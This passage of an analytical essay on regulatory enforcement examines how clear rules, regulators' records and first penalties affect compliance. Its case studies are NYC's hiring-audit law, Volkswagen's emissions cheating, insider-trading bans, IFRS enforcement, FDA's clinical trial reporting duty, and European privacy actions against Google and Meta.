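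All 32 companies in the city's review had already published an audit, so the review could not have found an employer that had failed to publish a required one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department, in its reply, said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to start looking for breaches that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

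The unclear scope made enforcement harder, because an inspector who finds no bias audit must ask how the employer makes its decisions to know whether one was required. A missing lead certificate, by contrast, is itself a breach. But the department also overlooked faults in documents it reviewed, which the unclear definition of a covered tool doesn't explain. There may soon be better evidence of how much the definition matters. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. If stronger enforcement leads hundreds of employers to publish audits under the same definition, the definition was a smaller obstacle than it now seems.

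### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

The American limit on nitrogen oxides was clear and clearly applied to Volkswagen's diesel cars, but regulators had a weak method of measuring the emissions.

Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, distinguish means-based regulation, which names the technology a firm must use, from performance regulation, which sets a target and lets the firm choose how to reach it. Limits on car emissions are performance regulation. To check compliance, a laboratory runs each car on rollers through the same fixed sequence of speeds, so that the results are comparable.

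The fixed sequence also made cheating easier. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The company sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of diesel cars taken on the road with portable instruments, and two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit. The company admitted to the software in September 2015. EPA said about 482,000 of the cars were on American roads and that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

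Although the law was precise, with a clear scope and a standard test, a large breach went undetected for about six years. A vaguer limit would not have helped, because the problem was that laboratory measurements differed from what people breathed. Requiring a specific technology might not have helped either, because the software could still have turned the device down on the road even if an inspector had confirmed that the right one was in the car.

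The EPA could act because American law also bans "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving. That ban is closer to a standard, since someone has to decide what counts as normal. Without it, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars had passed the test the law prescribed.

The European version of the ban shows how such flexibility can cause delay. A 2007 regulation prohibited defeat devices but made an exception where a carmaker needed one to protect the engine. Carmakers relied on that exception until the EU's Court of Justice read it narrowly in December 2020. The general ban covered tricks that no fixed test would have caught, but firms could dispute its meaning for 13 years.

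Since 2017 the EU has also required road tests for new types of car. The limit is still a number, but a carmaker can no longer prepare only for one known sequence of speeds.

### Which parts of a law need to be exact

A law's scope matters most for how quickly firms comply. When firms decide privately whether a law covers them, outsiders can't identify the late ones, and exact duties and deadlines do little to help. New York could have based its definition on something outsiders can see. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicant data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An easier change would be to require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it is exempt. Employers would still decide whether they were exempt, but inspectors could check their reasons.

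The measurement needs an exact definition of a breach and has to track what legislators care about, but it need not be predictable in every detail. Volkswagen's scheme depended on knowing what the test would look like, but a toy maker gains nothing from knowing which toy a laboratory will pick if they all contain too little lead to matter.

Making a deadline hard to postpone matters more than making it precise. The lead limits and the testing duty both had clear dates, but the commission could suspend the testing duty by a vote, while the final lead limit took effect unless the commission found that firms could not meet it. Even a deadline that is not postponed may achieve little if nobody enforces it, as happened with the American duty to report clinical trial results.

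A law can often let firms choose how to comply. Congress didn't tell toy makers how to remove lead, and didn't need to, because a laboratory could measure how much was left. When a regulator can't measure the result so easily, the law has to say more about what firms must do. European law required websites to get consent for cookies, and firms spent years disputing what counted as a valid request for consent.

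## Whether a law works before anyone is punished

A firm that knows exactly what a law requires may still find it cheaper to break it. Economists usually model the decision as a comparison. Let g be the firm's gain from the breach, F the penalty, and p the chance that a regulator will catch and punish it. The firm complies when

p × F > g.

Suppose a pan maker saves $60,000 a year by not testing for lead, and the fine is $400,000. The maker should test if it thinks the chance of a fine that year is above 15%. It can look up the fine in the statute and the cost of testing on a laboratory's price list. But it has to estimate the chance of a fine from what the regulator has done to other firms, and under a new law the regulator hasn't acted against any yet.

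So the firm has to guess. Say it thinks the regulator is equally likely to be active, catching a fifth of offenders each year, or inactive, catching none. It then estimates p at 10% and the expected fine at $40,000, so it doesn't test. If the regulator then fines a competitor, the firm learns that the regulator is active. Its estimate of p rises to 20% and the expected fine to $80,000, so testing becomes the cheaper choice, although neither the law nor the penalty has changed.

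A year without fines has the opposite effect. If ten makers are breaking the law, an active regulator would miss all of them about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). A firm that sees no fines in the first year should therefore cut its belief that the regulator is active from 50% to about 10%, and its estimate of p to about 2%. On this reasoning, a law that firms are breaking deters them less after each year without fines.

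In the model, a maker that would save less than $40,000 by not testing should test from the start. Some firms also obey a new law out of conscience or concern for their reputation. But the model suggests that the first penalty can matter far more than its size would indicate.

### A survey of 103 stock markets

Many countries banned insider trading, which means dealing in shares on the basis of confidential information, but then didn't enforce the ban. These bans can be used to test whether a law works before anyone is punished. To find these countries, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, asked national regulators and every stock exchange they could identify when the country had banned insider trading and when it had first prosecuted anyone for it, successfully or not. Collecting all the answers took a year.

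| Type of market | Countries | With a law | With a prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Emerging | 81 | 65 | 20 |
| All | 103 | 87 | 38 |

Most of this was recent. Before 1990, only 34 countries had a law and nine had prosecuted anyone.

The full paper, reprinted in the World Bank's *A Reader in International Corporate Finance*, lists the dates for each country. Germany brought its first case a year after its law, Sweden 19 years after, and the United States 27 years after. The median wait was five years among the 38 countries that had prosecuted someone. The median rises to ten to twelve years when the Kaplan–Meier method is used to include the 49 countries that had a law but no prosecution.

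Bhattacharya and Daouk then looked at each country's cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding its shares. Insider trading should raise that return, because dealers who fear that a seller has inside information will offer less for the shares, and investors want compensation for that cost. Large shareholders may also choose to profit from managers' tips rather than do the harder work of supervising the managers.

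The cost of equity can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated it in four ways, using share returns, returns adjusted for risk, dividend yields, and bankers' ratings of each country's credit. They also allowed for the date each country opened its market to foreign investors. All four estimates fell after the first prosecution, by between 0.3 and 7 percentage points a year. The law alone had no statistically significant effect on any of them.

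Even the top of that range is less implausible than it looks, because the fall came mainly from emerging markets, where shares typically returned 18% to 28% a year. But when Bhattacharya and Daouk repeated the tests with a method that doesn't treat countries as independent of one another, the fall was no longer statistically significant on two of the four measures.

The researchers' explanation for why the first case matters is similar to the pan example. Even a perfunctory first case shows that prosecutions can happen, so the perceived chance of another one jumps. The researchers could check this only in the three countries for which they had a full list of prosecutions. There, the estimated effect of the first case was about 25% larger than that of the second, but the estimate for the first was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

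Other evidence suggests that a law has some effect even without a prosecution. *The World Price of Insider Trading* also reports that share turnover rose by about a third after a country enacted a law and by about 55% after a prosecution. However, the paper tested the two events separately, so some of the rise after the law may have come from later prosecutions. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* finds that countries with stricter laws tend to have more liquid markets and more accurate share prices. The laws may have caused this, or countries with well-run markets may write stricter laws.

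### How an unused law can do harm

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) argued in *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* that an unenforced law can be worse than none. Their argument requires two conditions: everyone is better off if all obey the law than if none do, although each person gains by breaking it, and some people obey even without enforcement.

In a simple version of their model, applied to insider trading, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 more or $1 less than people expect. There are as many insiders as ordinary traders, and the insiders' information is right 60% of the time. With no law, all of them trade, so half of the sell orders a dealer receives come from insiders. The dealer loses an average of 20 cents on each of those (0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1), and therefore bids 10 cents below the expected value.

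Now the country bans insider trading but doesn't enforce the ban, and half the insiders stop. The others have less competition and can trade more, so it becomes worthwhile for them to pay for information that is always right. Only a third of the sell orders now come from insiders, but each one means a loss of $1, so the dealer bids 33 cents below the expected value. A company selling new shares gets less for them than it did before the ban. If the country enforced the ban, the discount would disappear.

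More generally, let γ be the number of insiders per ordinary trader, q the chance that their information is right, and f the share of insiders who ignore an unenforced law. The law makes things worse when

fγ/(1 + fγ) > (2q − 1) × γ/(1 + γ).

So the harm is most likely when many insiders ignore the law and their original information was poor. It also requires that perfect information costs too much for insiders to buy it without a law, but not so much that they would never buy it.

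Bhattacharya and Daouk went back to their earlier data and tested laws and prosecutions together. In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country had a law but didn't enforce it. In developed countries, the cost didn't change significantly. An enforced law lowered the cost in both.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the rise. "Emerging market" is a crude stand-in for a place where many insiders ignore the law, so the researchers tried five other measures. Corruption and controls on foreign capital gave the expected result. The share of foreign investors, the protection of small shareholders and the level of public trust did not, although the researchers had only one year of figures for the last two.

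The argument also applies only when breaking the law gives some protection against others who break it, as carrying a gun might in a lawless town. Bhattacharya and Daouk exclude pollution because a factory can't protect itself from its neighbours' smoke by producing more of its own.

### Prosecutions or better institutions

A country that starts to prosecute insider trading may also be improving its courts, civil service and treatment of investors. Any of these changes could lower the cost of equity, and the first prosecution might only be a sign of them.

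Bhattacharya and Daouk raised this problem themselves in 2002. Countries' credit ratings also rose after a first prosecution, and they saw no reason why one case should directly affect a government's credit. They suspected that the higher ratings and the lower cost of equity both reflected the market's growing appeal to outside investors, and were reluctant to say that prosecutions caused the cost of equity to fall. They also thought governments might prosecute when the cost of equity was unusually high, which would make their estimates too large.

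In the 2009 paper, they allowed for the possibility that passing and enforcing the law depended on the past cost of equity and on ratings of corruption, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy. Countries were more likely to pass and enforce these laws when law and order or the bureaucracy improved. The main results held, but this answers the objection only to the extent that those ratings capture what else was changing in those countries. Randomised inspections would give a cleaner answer, but countries do not choose the date of their first prosecution at random.

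Two European directives, which are EU laws that each member state has to write into its own law, come somewhat closer to an experiment. The Market Abuse Directive covered insider trading and market manipulation. The Transparency Directive covered company reporting and required each country to have an authority that checks it. Both mainly strengthened the enforcement of existing rules. Countries adopted them at different times, for reasons such as the pace of national legislative procedures, which have little to do with the state of the stock market. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2014) used these differences in timing in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, because a change that follows adoption in one country after another is harder to attribute to something else.

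Shares became more liquid, meaning easier to trade without moving the price, as the directives took effect. The gains were larger in countries that implemented the directives strictly and in those that already had strong securities regulation. Countries with weak regulation fell further behind after all the countries had adopted the same rules.

Leuz, summarising an earlier version of the paper with the same title, added that strict implementation helped mostly where regulators were already strong and relatively well staffed. One explanation was that whatever had held back a country's regulation in the past was still there when the new rules came in.

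Even when a law is new, firms can estimate p from how the same regulator has enforced older laws. A new law may therefore work before its first case if the regulator has a strong record, and do little for years if the record is poor.

### New accounting rules, with and without new inspectors

From 2005, the EU required most listed companies to prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. It also told governments to make sure companies complied, but let each government decide how. Some created new inspectors and others changed little.

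*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) compared share liquidity in up to 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom substantially strengthened enforcement when they switched to IFRS, the international accounting standards. Liquidity there rose by 18% to 23% on the researchers' combined measure. They found no clear gain in the rest of the EU or in countries outside it that adopted the standards.

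Australia had an enforcement system like Britain's but didn't change it when the new standards came in, and liquidity didn't rise significantly there, so strong institutions don't explain the difference. In the five countries, shares also became more liquid at companies that had voluntarily adopted IFRS years earlier, even though the switch changed little for them. Early adopters' shares did not become more liquid in EU countries without new enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS, and liquidity rose by about 15%.

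The new enforcement was mostly checking. Before 2005, nobody in Germany routinely examined whether listed companies followed accounting standards. A new panel then reviewed about 130 companies a year, roughly 15% of the total, and found errors in about a third of those it reviewed. Its main sanction was to publish the errors, which moved share prices. Norway's regulator wrote to every listed company in January 2005 to warn of stricter enforcement and list the possible penalties. In the Netherlands, reviews began in late 2005, but the first sanctions came only in 2007.

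So companies in these countries could see that p had risen before the regulator had punished anyone. The study can't show whether that was enough to change what they did, because it measures a lasting change in liquidity over a period that includes the first sanctions. Germany also tightened its rules on auditors in 2005, and Christensen and colleagues accept that such reforms may explain some of the gains in liquidity.

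Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, give the standards more credit. They read the same results as evidence that better standards and better enforcement are both necessary. But liquidity improved in Japan without the new standards, which counts against their reading.

Bonsall, Muller and Yu present a more serious challenge in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption* (2024). They reproduced the main 2013 pattern, then used a different measure of trading costs and a narrower period, 2005 to 2007, and looked separately at companies whose shares were hard to trade. With these changes, they found that liquidity improved in EU countries that had not strengthened enforcement, including some with weak regulation. The improvement was about three times as large for companies with very high trading costs as for those with very low ones. An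 average across all companies could easily obscure a gain concentrated in the least liquid shares.

Both studies find gains where enforcement changed, so that result looks fairly secure. The claim that new standards achieve nothing without new enforcement looks less secure. The 2013 study is also a limited test of that claim, because the old national standards in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway already resembled IFRS.

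### From share prices to conduct

Liquidity and the cost of equity depend on what investors believe about insiders and company accounts. Investors could become more confident after a well-publicised prosecution even if insiders carried on as before, so these results can't be used to measure the length of a compliance gap.

The researchers chose such measures partly because the conduct is hard to see. Insiders don't report their illegal trades, and Bhattacharya and Daouk point out that even confidential case files give researchers only an unrepresentative sample. Christensen and colleagues argue that liquidity has a clear theoretical link to the quality of companies' accounting reports. It also responds quickly, which helps to separate the effects of reforms that happened close together.

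*Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2023) provides some direct evidence on conduct, using records from 530 SEC investigations and two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. When the risk rose, insiders traded less aggressively, traded earlier, and concentrated on more valuable tips. This fits the deterrence model, except that insiders can choose how much to trade as well as whether to trade. But the records cover only people the SEC investigated, so they can't show how many others gave up insider trading altogether.

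Evidence from other countries is less encouraging. Mexico banned insider trading in 1975 but had prosecuted nobody by 1999, and earlier work by Bhattacharya, Daouk and others found that the ban did not deter insiders there. Bhattacharya and Daouk also cite a 2005 study by Bris, which found that insider trading became more common and more profitable after enforcement began, although harsher laws did deter it. One of Bris's explanations for the higher profits is that prosecutions remove some insiders and leave more profit for the rest. If so, a falling cost of equity doesn't prove that insiders are behaving better. Breaches are much easier to count when the law requires firms to do something in public, as with the American duty to report clinical trial results.

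## Clinical trial results: a clear duty with little enforcement

A clinical trial tests a drug or medical device on people. When sponsors publish only the trials that went well, treatments look better than they are. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, enacted in September 2007, therefore requires the sponsors of many American trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. The sponsor may be a company, a university or a public body. The deadline is usually one year after the sponsor collects the last data on the trial's main outcome.

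The duty to post trial results is unusually easy to check, because the register shows whether and when each sponsor posted. Congress wanted the results to be available, so posting them achieves the law's purpose as well as meeting its formal requirement.

It was harder to tell which trials the law covered. It leaves out the earliest drug trials (phase 1), feasibility tests of devices and studies that only observe patients. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of registered studies that began between 2017 and 2023. In September 2016, nine years after enactment, the government published a final rule that clarified the scope and extended the duty to trials of products not yet approved. The rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were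 due a year later.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, enforces the duty. It sent its first formal notice of a breach in April 2021, more than 13 years after the duty became law.

### How many sponsors report

Leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, predicted that the 2017 rule would bring "rapid increases" in reporting, according to the University of Oxford. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the 4,209 trials whose results were due under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials, late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

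| Trials counted | Number | On time | At any time | No results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended 2008 to August 2012 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Due by September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| FDA analysis, 2026 | not given | not given | 70.4% | 29.6% |

The first row comes from *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*. Comparing it with the second exaggerates the improvement, because the older count included some industry trials that the law didn't cover, and because sponsors didn't have to report on products that FDA hadn't approved until 2017. Still, some of the rise is probably real. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, writing as head of FDA's drug centre, cites a study he co-wrote that found better reporting after the rule, particularly for trials with NIH funding. NIH introduced its own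 reporting policy for those trials at about the same time, so the clearer rule may not explain all of the improvement.

The 2026 figure of 29.6% comes from an internal analysis that FDA announced that spring. It counts trials that were past their deadline and had no results submitted, whereas DeVito and colleagues' 40.9% is the share of trials that met the deadline. A trial whose results were submitted two years late would count as missing the deadline in DeVito and colleagues' analysis, but FDA would not include it among trials with no results. The closest match for FDA's figure is therefore the 36.2% of trials that had no results in 2019.

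Even the fall from 36.2% to 29.6% doesn't show that sponsors became more diligent. The oldest trials in the 2019 count were only about 20 months past their deadline, while some in FDA's count could have been eight years past theirs. FDA did not disclose the period it examined, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*. If 40% of sponsors always reported on time, another 25% within a year of the deadline, and 10% later still, the share of missing results would fall from 35% one year after the deadline to 25% several years later, with no change in how sponsors behave.

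Sponsors who missed the deadline in 2019 typically missed it by a short time. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, DeVito and colleagues found that half of the trials had results within 424 days of completion, 59 days past the deadline. But on-time reporting was still only about 40% in 2021 and much the same in 2022. If compliance means that half of the covered trials report on time, the compliance gap had already lasted more than 14 years and had not closed.

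### From a warning to a fine

FDA usually begins with a warning letter, which it calls a Pre-Notice, and checks the register again after 30 days. If the results are still missing, it can publish a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. It decides whether to seek a fine only after that, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day and had risen with inflation to $14,724 by 2025. A sponsor that still had not posted its results a year after those two periods could owe more than $5 million.

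FDA sent the first formal notice to Acceleron Pharma, a drug company, over a trial that reached its completion date in June 2017. The results were due in June 2018. FDA first wrote to the company in July 2020, and Acceleron ignored the letter, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* (2021). FDA sent the formal notice in April 2021, and Acceleron reported the results within a month. They were about three years late, and about two of those years had passed before FDA first contacted the company.

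*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that, by 24 April 2026, FDA had issued 232 warning letters since 2013 and eight formal notices. FDA had not fined anyone. In July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties still showed no fine against any of the eight recipients.

In the deterrence model, sponsors have little reason to report on time, because a sponsor that waits for a warning letter and then reports within 30 days can expect to pay nothing. Sending more letters would get sponsors to report sooner, but the expected fine for missing the deadline would still be about zero. The daily fine applies only to sponsors that ignore two warnings, and FDA has not yet imposed it.

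Warnings are also rare. FDA sent 58 between 2013 and April 2021, about seven a year, and then about 35 a year until April 2026. At 35 a year, FDA would need more than 80 years to send one warning for each of the almost 3,000 trials that had overdue results in 2021.

FDA (2024) defended this approach in its reply to a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group that wanted at least 250 letters a year. To impose a fine, FDA has to prove the breach, offer a hearing before a judge, and defend the decision in up to two appeals. Even to send a warning, staff have to read confidential files to confirm that the law covers the trial. FDA refused to set a target but agreed to publish the letters, and it had put all the earlier ones online in December 2023.

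According to the same reply, more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few breaches. That is hard to reconcile with FDA's later finding that almost 30% of the trials very likely required to report results had not reported any. Inspectors may mostly visit sponsors seeking approval for a product, and those sponsors may keep more careful records.

### Whether the letters worked

Until FDA published the letters, outsiders had to request them under freedom of information law. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross obtained all 58 letters that FDA had sent by 29 April 2021 for their paper *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (2021). Fifty-seven were about missing results and one was about a missing registration. By mid-August 2021, more than 90% of the 57 recipients had supplied what was missing. Those that submitted results took a median of about three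 weeks from the date of the letter.

That median leaves out the sponsors that never responded, but at most five of the 57 were still missing results, so including them would change the median only slightly.

A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The FDA chose the recipients, and some of them might have reported soon anyway. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a randomised trial, run by Maruani and colleagues in 2014, that gives a rough estimate of how many. They emailed some investigators a reminder that they had to post results, and sent the others nothing. After six months, results were up for 24% of the trials in the reminder group and 14% in the control group.

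If the control group's 14% was spread evenly over the six months, results would be reported for about 1.7% of overdue trials in any three weeks without a reminder. At that rate, about one of FDA's 57 recipients would have reported within three weeks of its letter, but about 26 did. The control group's trials were of drugs already on sale, so the rate without a letter may have been different for FDA's recipients, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the result. The letters very probably caused most of the quick responses.

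How FDA selects recipients matters more for predicting what would happen if it wrote to everyone. FDA gives priority to trials with a large effect on public health and to sponsors that often break the rules. Repeat offenders may be less likely to comply than other sponsors, which would make the letters look less effective than they are. But FDA staff also check that the law covers a trial before they write. Without that check, a mass mailing would go to some sponsors that have no duty to report results and to others that no longer exist. FDA has closed some cases without getting results because the company was defunct.

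The effect on recipients is also poor evidence about whether warnings deter other sponsors. FDA did not publish its warnings before December 2023, so most sponsors could not have known that a competitor had received one. It did publish the formal notices from 2021, but they were few and carried no fine, and the on-time rate stayed near 40%. Ramachandran and colleagues found that none of the early warnings went to a federal agency, although NIH was responsible for many of the overdue trials.

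NIH can withhold grants from institutions that don't report trial results, but it historically took no enforcement action of its own. A federal audit in 2022 found that more than half of the NIH trials it examined did not meet reporting requirements, according to a paper by UAEM. NIH has since sent more than 300 letters to the institutions it funds.

### Muddle or concealment

In 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA regulation, think such cases are a minority. In their experience, sponsors miss deadlines because staff leave, nobody has clear responsibility for the task, or the original company has closed. Two other lawyers say in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that sponsors often don't know about the duty or forget it while they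 work on a journal article. Lawyers who represent sponsors have an interest in this explanation, but interviews with trial staff support it. Califf and colleagues report that confusion about the requirements was the main difficulty those staff described.

The pattern of failures also fits muddle better than concealment for profit. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry as for universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside the US government. If 30% of those sponsors' trials were on time, that would mean about 57% for industry. Trials backed by the US government did worst, according to CRSToday Europe's *Study Finds Fewer Than Half of US Clinical Trials Complied* (2020). Companies have the most to lose financially from a bad result, so they should do worst if they were mainly protecting their share prices. University researchers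 can also have reasons to bury a disappointing trial, so the pattern doesn't rule out concealment. The register can't show directly whether sponsors were hiding failures, because the results that would show it are missing.

Size made an even larger difference. The odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Large companies usually have a department for regulatory paperwork, while universities often had almost nobody to do it. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared two surveys of American academic centres. In the first, from 2016 and 2017, the median centre had 0.08 of a full-time post for this work, or about three hours a week. By 2023 it had half a post, and the share of centres with a policy on reporting results had risen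 from 35% to 68%.

Some of that growth may reflect which centres answered. The second survey went only to centres that had answered the first. About a third of them didn't reply, while every major cancer centre did. More staff and new policies don't guarantee that centres will report more results, though they seem to have helped in some places. The Medical University of South Carolina reported a 98% increase in compliance within a year of measures that included hiring a full-time administrator.

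Muddle therefore seems to explain many of the failures, but it isn't a separate explanation from weak enforcement. A university decides how many people to assign to reporting, and it has less reason to pay for them when there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Most of the sponsors that FDA warned fixed the problem within weeks. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause, since three quarters of the trials in Maruani's reminder group still had no results six months later. Some of those reminder emails may have gone unread, but a letter from the regulator probably also gives the task higher priority.

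The threat of bad publicity can achieve some of what enforcement does, without requiring FDA to prove a breach. The news site STAT published the reporting records of 40 named institutions, and its 2020 follow-up found that their reporting had improved greatly. Other factors, including the 2017 rule, may also have contributed.

### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026, FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. That is many more than it had warned in the previous 13 years. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and came before the usual warning letter, so a sponsor that ignored one could still expect two more warnings before a fine. Some recipients had already submitted results, but those results had not passed the National Library of Medicine's quality checks.

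There appears to be no public count of how many recipients then reported results. FDA could have learned more by first writing to a random half of the sponsors and comparing them with the rest a few months later. But a large effect should still be visible in the register. At the pace of Maruani's control group, sponsors would post results for about 50 of 3,000 overdue trials in three weeks without any message, and for well over 1,000 if the messages worked as well as the early warning letters.

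The true number probably lies in between. The March messages came from the regulator, unlike Maruani's emails, but FDA sent them in bulk and they carried a weaker threat than the earlier letters. FDA has since continued to write to individual sponsors, and in October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

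## Data protection: the same firms under fast and slow procedures

The FDA can act alone against a sponsor that withholds results, but rarely has. European privacy regulators fine firms far more readily, but how long a case takes depends partly on which law the firm has broken. A national regulator can enforce the rules on cookies by itself, while under the main data protection law it often has to work with regulators in other countries. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been through both procedures, and Google has been through the first several times.

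The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and which has applied since 25 May 2018. It allows a firm to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, including the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the firm's "legitimate interests".

Cookies come under an older law, the ePrivacy Directive. They are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, either to run features such as a shopping basket or to track people for advertising. Since a 2009 amendment, websites have needed consent for any cookie that isn't strictly necessary. The directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, so the GDPR raised the standard for cookies too. Consent now has to be "freely given", a general standard that regulators had to make more precise.

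### What changed in May 2018

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states through most of 2018. Between January and the end of May, the share with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% to 84.5%, and the share with a cookie notice from 46.1% to 62.1%. Of the sites that already had a policy, 72.6% updated it around the time the law began to apply. Firms had two years to prepare, but half of the websites updated their policies in May 2018 itself. After that the changes almost stopped, and the share with a cookie notice rose only about one more percentage point by the autumn.

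Tracking did not fall overall. Of more than 6,500 websites, Degeling and colleagues found 147 that had stopped using tracking software and 37 that had started asking for explicit consent before switching it on.

Many of the new notices did not ask for consent in a valid way either. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites in September 2019. Each used one of the five leading consent platforms, companies that supply ready-made pop-ups. The paper set three minimum conditions for valid consent: visitors had to agree by a clear action, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

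Sixteen months after the GDPR began to apply, only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button to refuse everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or just visiting the page as consent. The 11.8% is a maximum, because the researchers did not check whether the information in the pop-ups was adequate.

### Google's missing button

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, first fined Google over cookies in December 2020, for a total of €100 million. Its inspectors had found that March that google.fr placed seven cookies on a visitor's computer on arrival, four of them purely for advertising, according to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNIL also ordered Google to explain its cookies properly within three months or pay €100,000 for each day of delay, and Google met the deadline.

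Visitors to Google's sites could still accept cookies with one click but needed five to refuse them. CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021) describes how that changed. In February 2021, CNIL's staff sent Google a non-binding letter advising it to put an "I refuse" button beside "I accept", but Google did not add the button.

CNIL began receiving complaints about the five clicks on 18 March 2021. Inspectors checked google.fr and youtube.com on 1 June, and an investigator proposed a fine on 2 September. CNIL heard Google on 25 November and reached its decision on 31 December. Google had asked CNIL to suspend the case and postpone the hearing. CNIL refused both requests but gave Google a few extra weeks to reply.

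Google also argued that CNIL had no authority to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a firm that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters, which for Google is Ireland. CNIL replied that placing and reading a cookie comes under the ePrivacy Directive, which each country enforces for itself, while the GDPR governs what a firm does with the data afterwards. By the end of January 2022, the French court had upheld the earlier fines and confirmed CNIL's power over Google's cookies.

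The new fines were €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, and both companies had three months to comply, according to DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022). In April 2022, Google began to show a "Reject all" button on YouTube in France and said the same choice would follow on Search and across Europe, according to its announcement, *New cookie choices in Europe* (Adhya, 2022). Facebook added a button labelled "only allow essential cookies", and the consultancy Aphaia reports that it met the deadline. CNIL closed the Facebook case on 11 July 2022.

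### Meta's legal ground for advertising

Meta's other case began on the day the GDPR started to apply, when the privacy campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram forced their users to accept personalised advertising. Meta had kept this advertising but had just rewritten its terms of service, before the GDPR applied, to make it part of its contract with each user. It argued that it therefore didn't need users' consent.

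Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator led the investigation. In October 2021 it circulated draft decisions that accepted, in principle, that Meta could rely on the contract. Regulators in other countries objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national regulators sit. In December 2022 the board overruled the Irish regulator, which fined Meta €390 million at the end of that month and gave it three months to comply.

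Meta responded in April 2023 by changing its legal ground from contract to legitimate interests, which let it keep showing personalised adverts to anyone who didn't object. In July the EU's Court of Justice largely rejected that ground too, and Norway's regulator used an emergency power to ban the practice there, backed by a daily fine. The board decided in late October to extend the ban across Europe. Meta began asking for consent in November, and users who refused had to pay for a subscription.

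| | Google: refusing cookies | Meta: ground for advertising |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | March 2021 | May 2018 |
| Decision | December 2021 | December 2022 |
| Change | April 2022 | November 2023 |
| Months from complaint to decision | 9.5 | 55 |
| Months from decision to change | 3.5 | 10 |
| Months in total | 13 | 65 |

Meta's case took 52 months longer. About 45 of those months passed before any regulator had ordered Meta to change its advertising.

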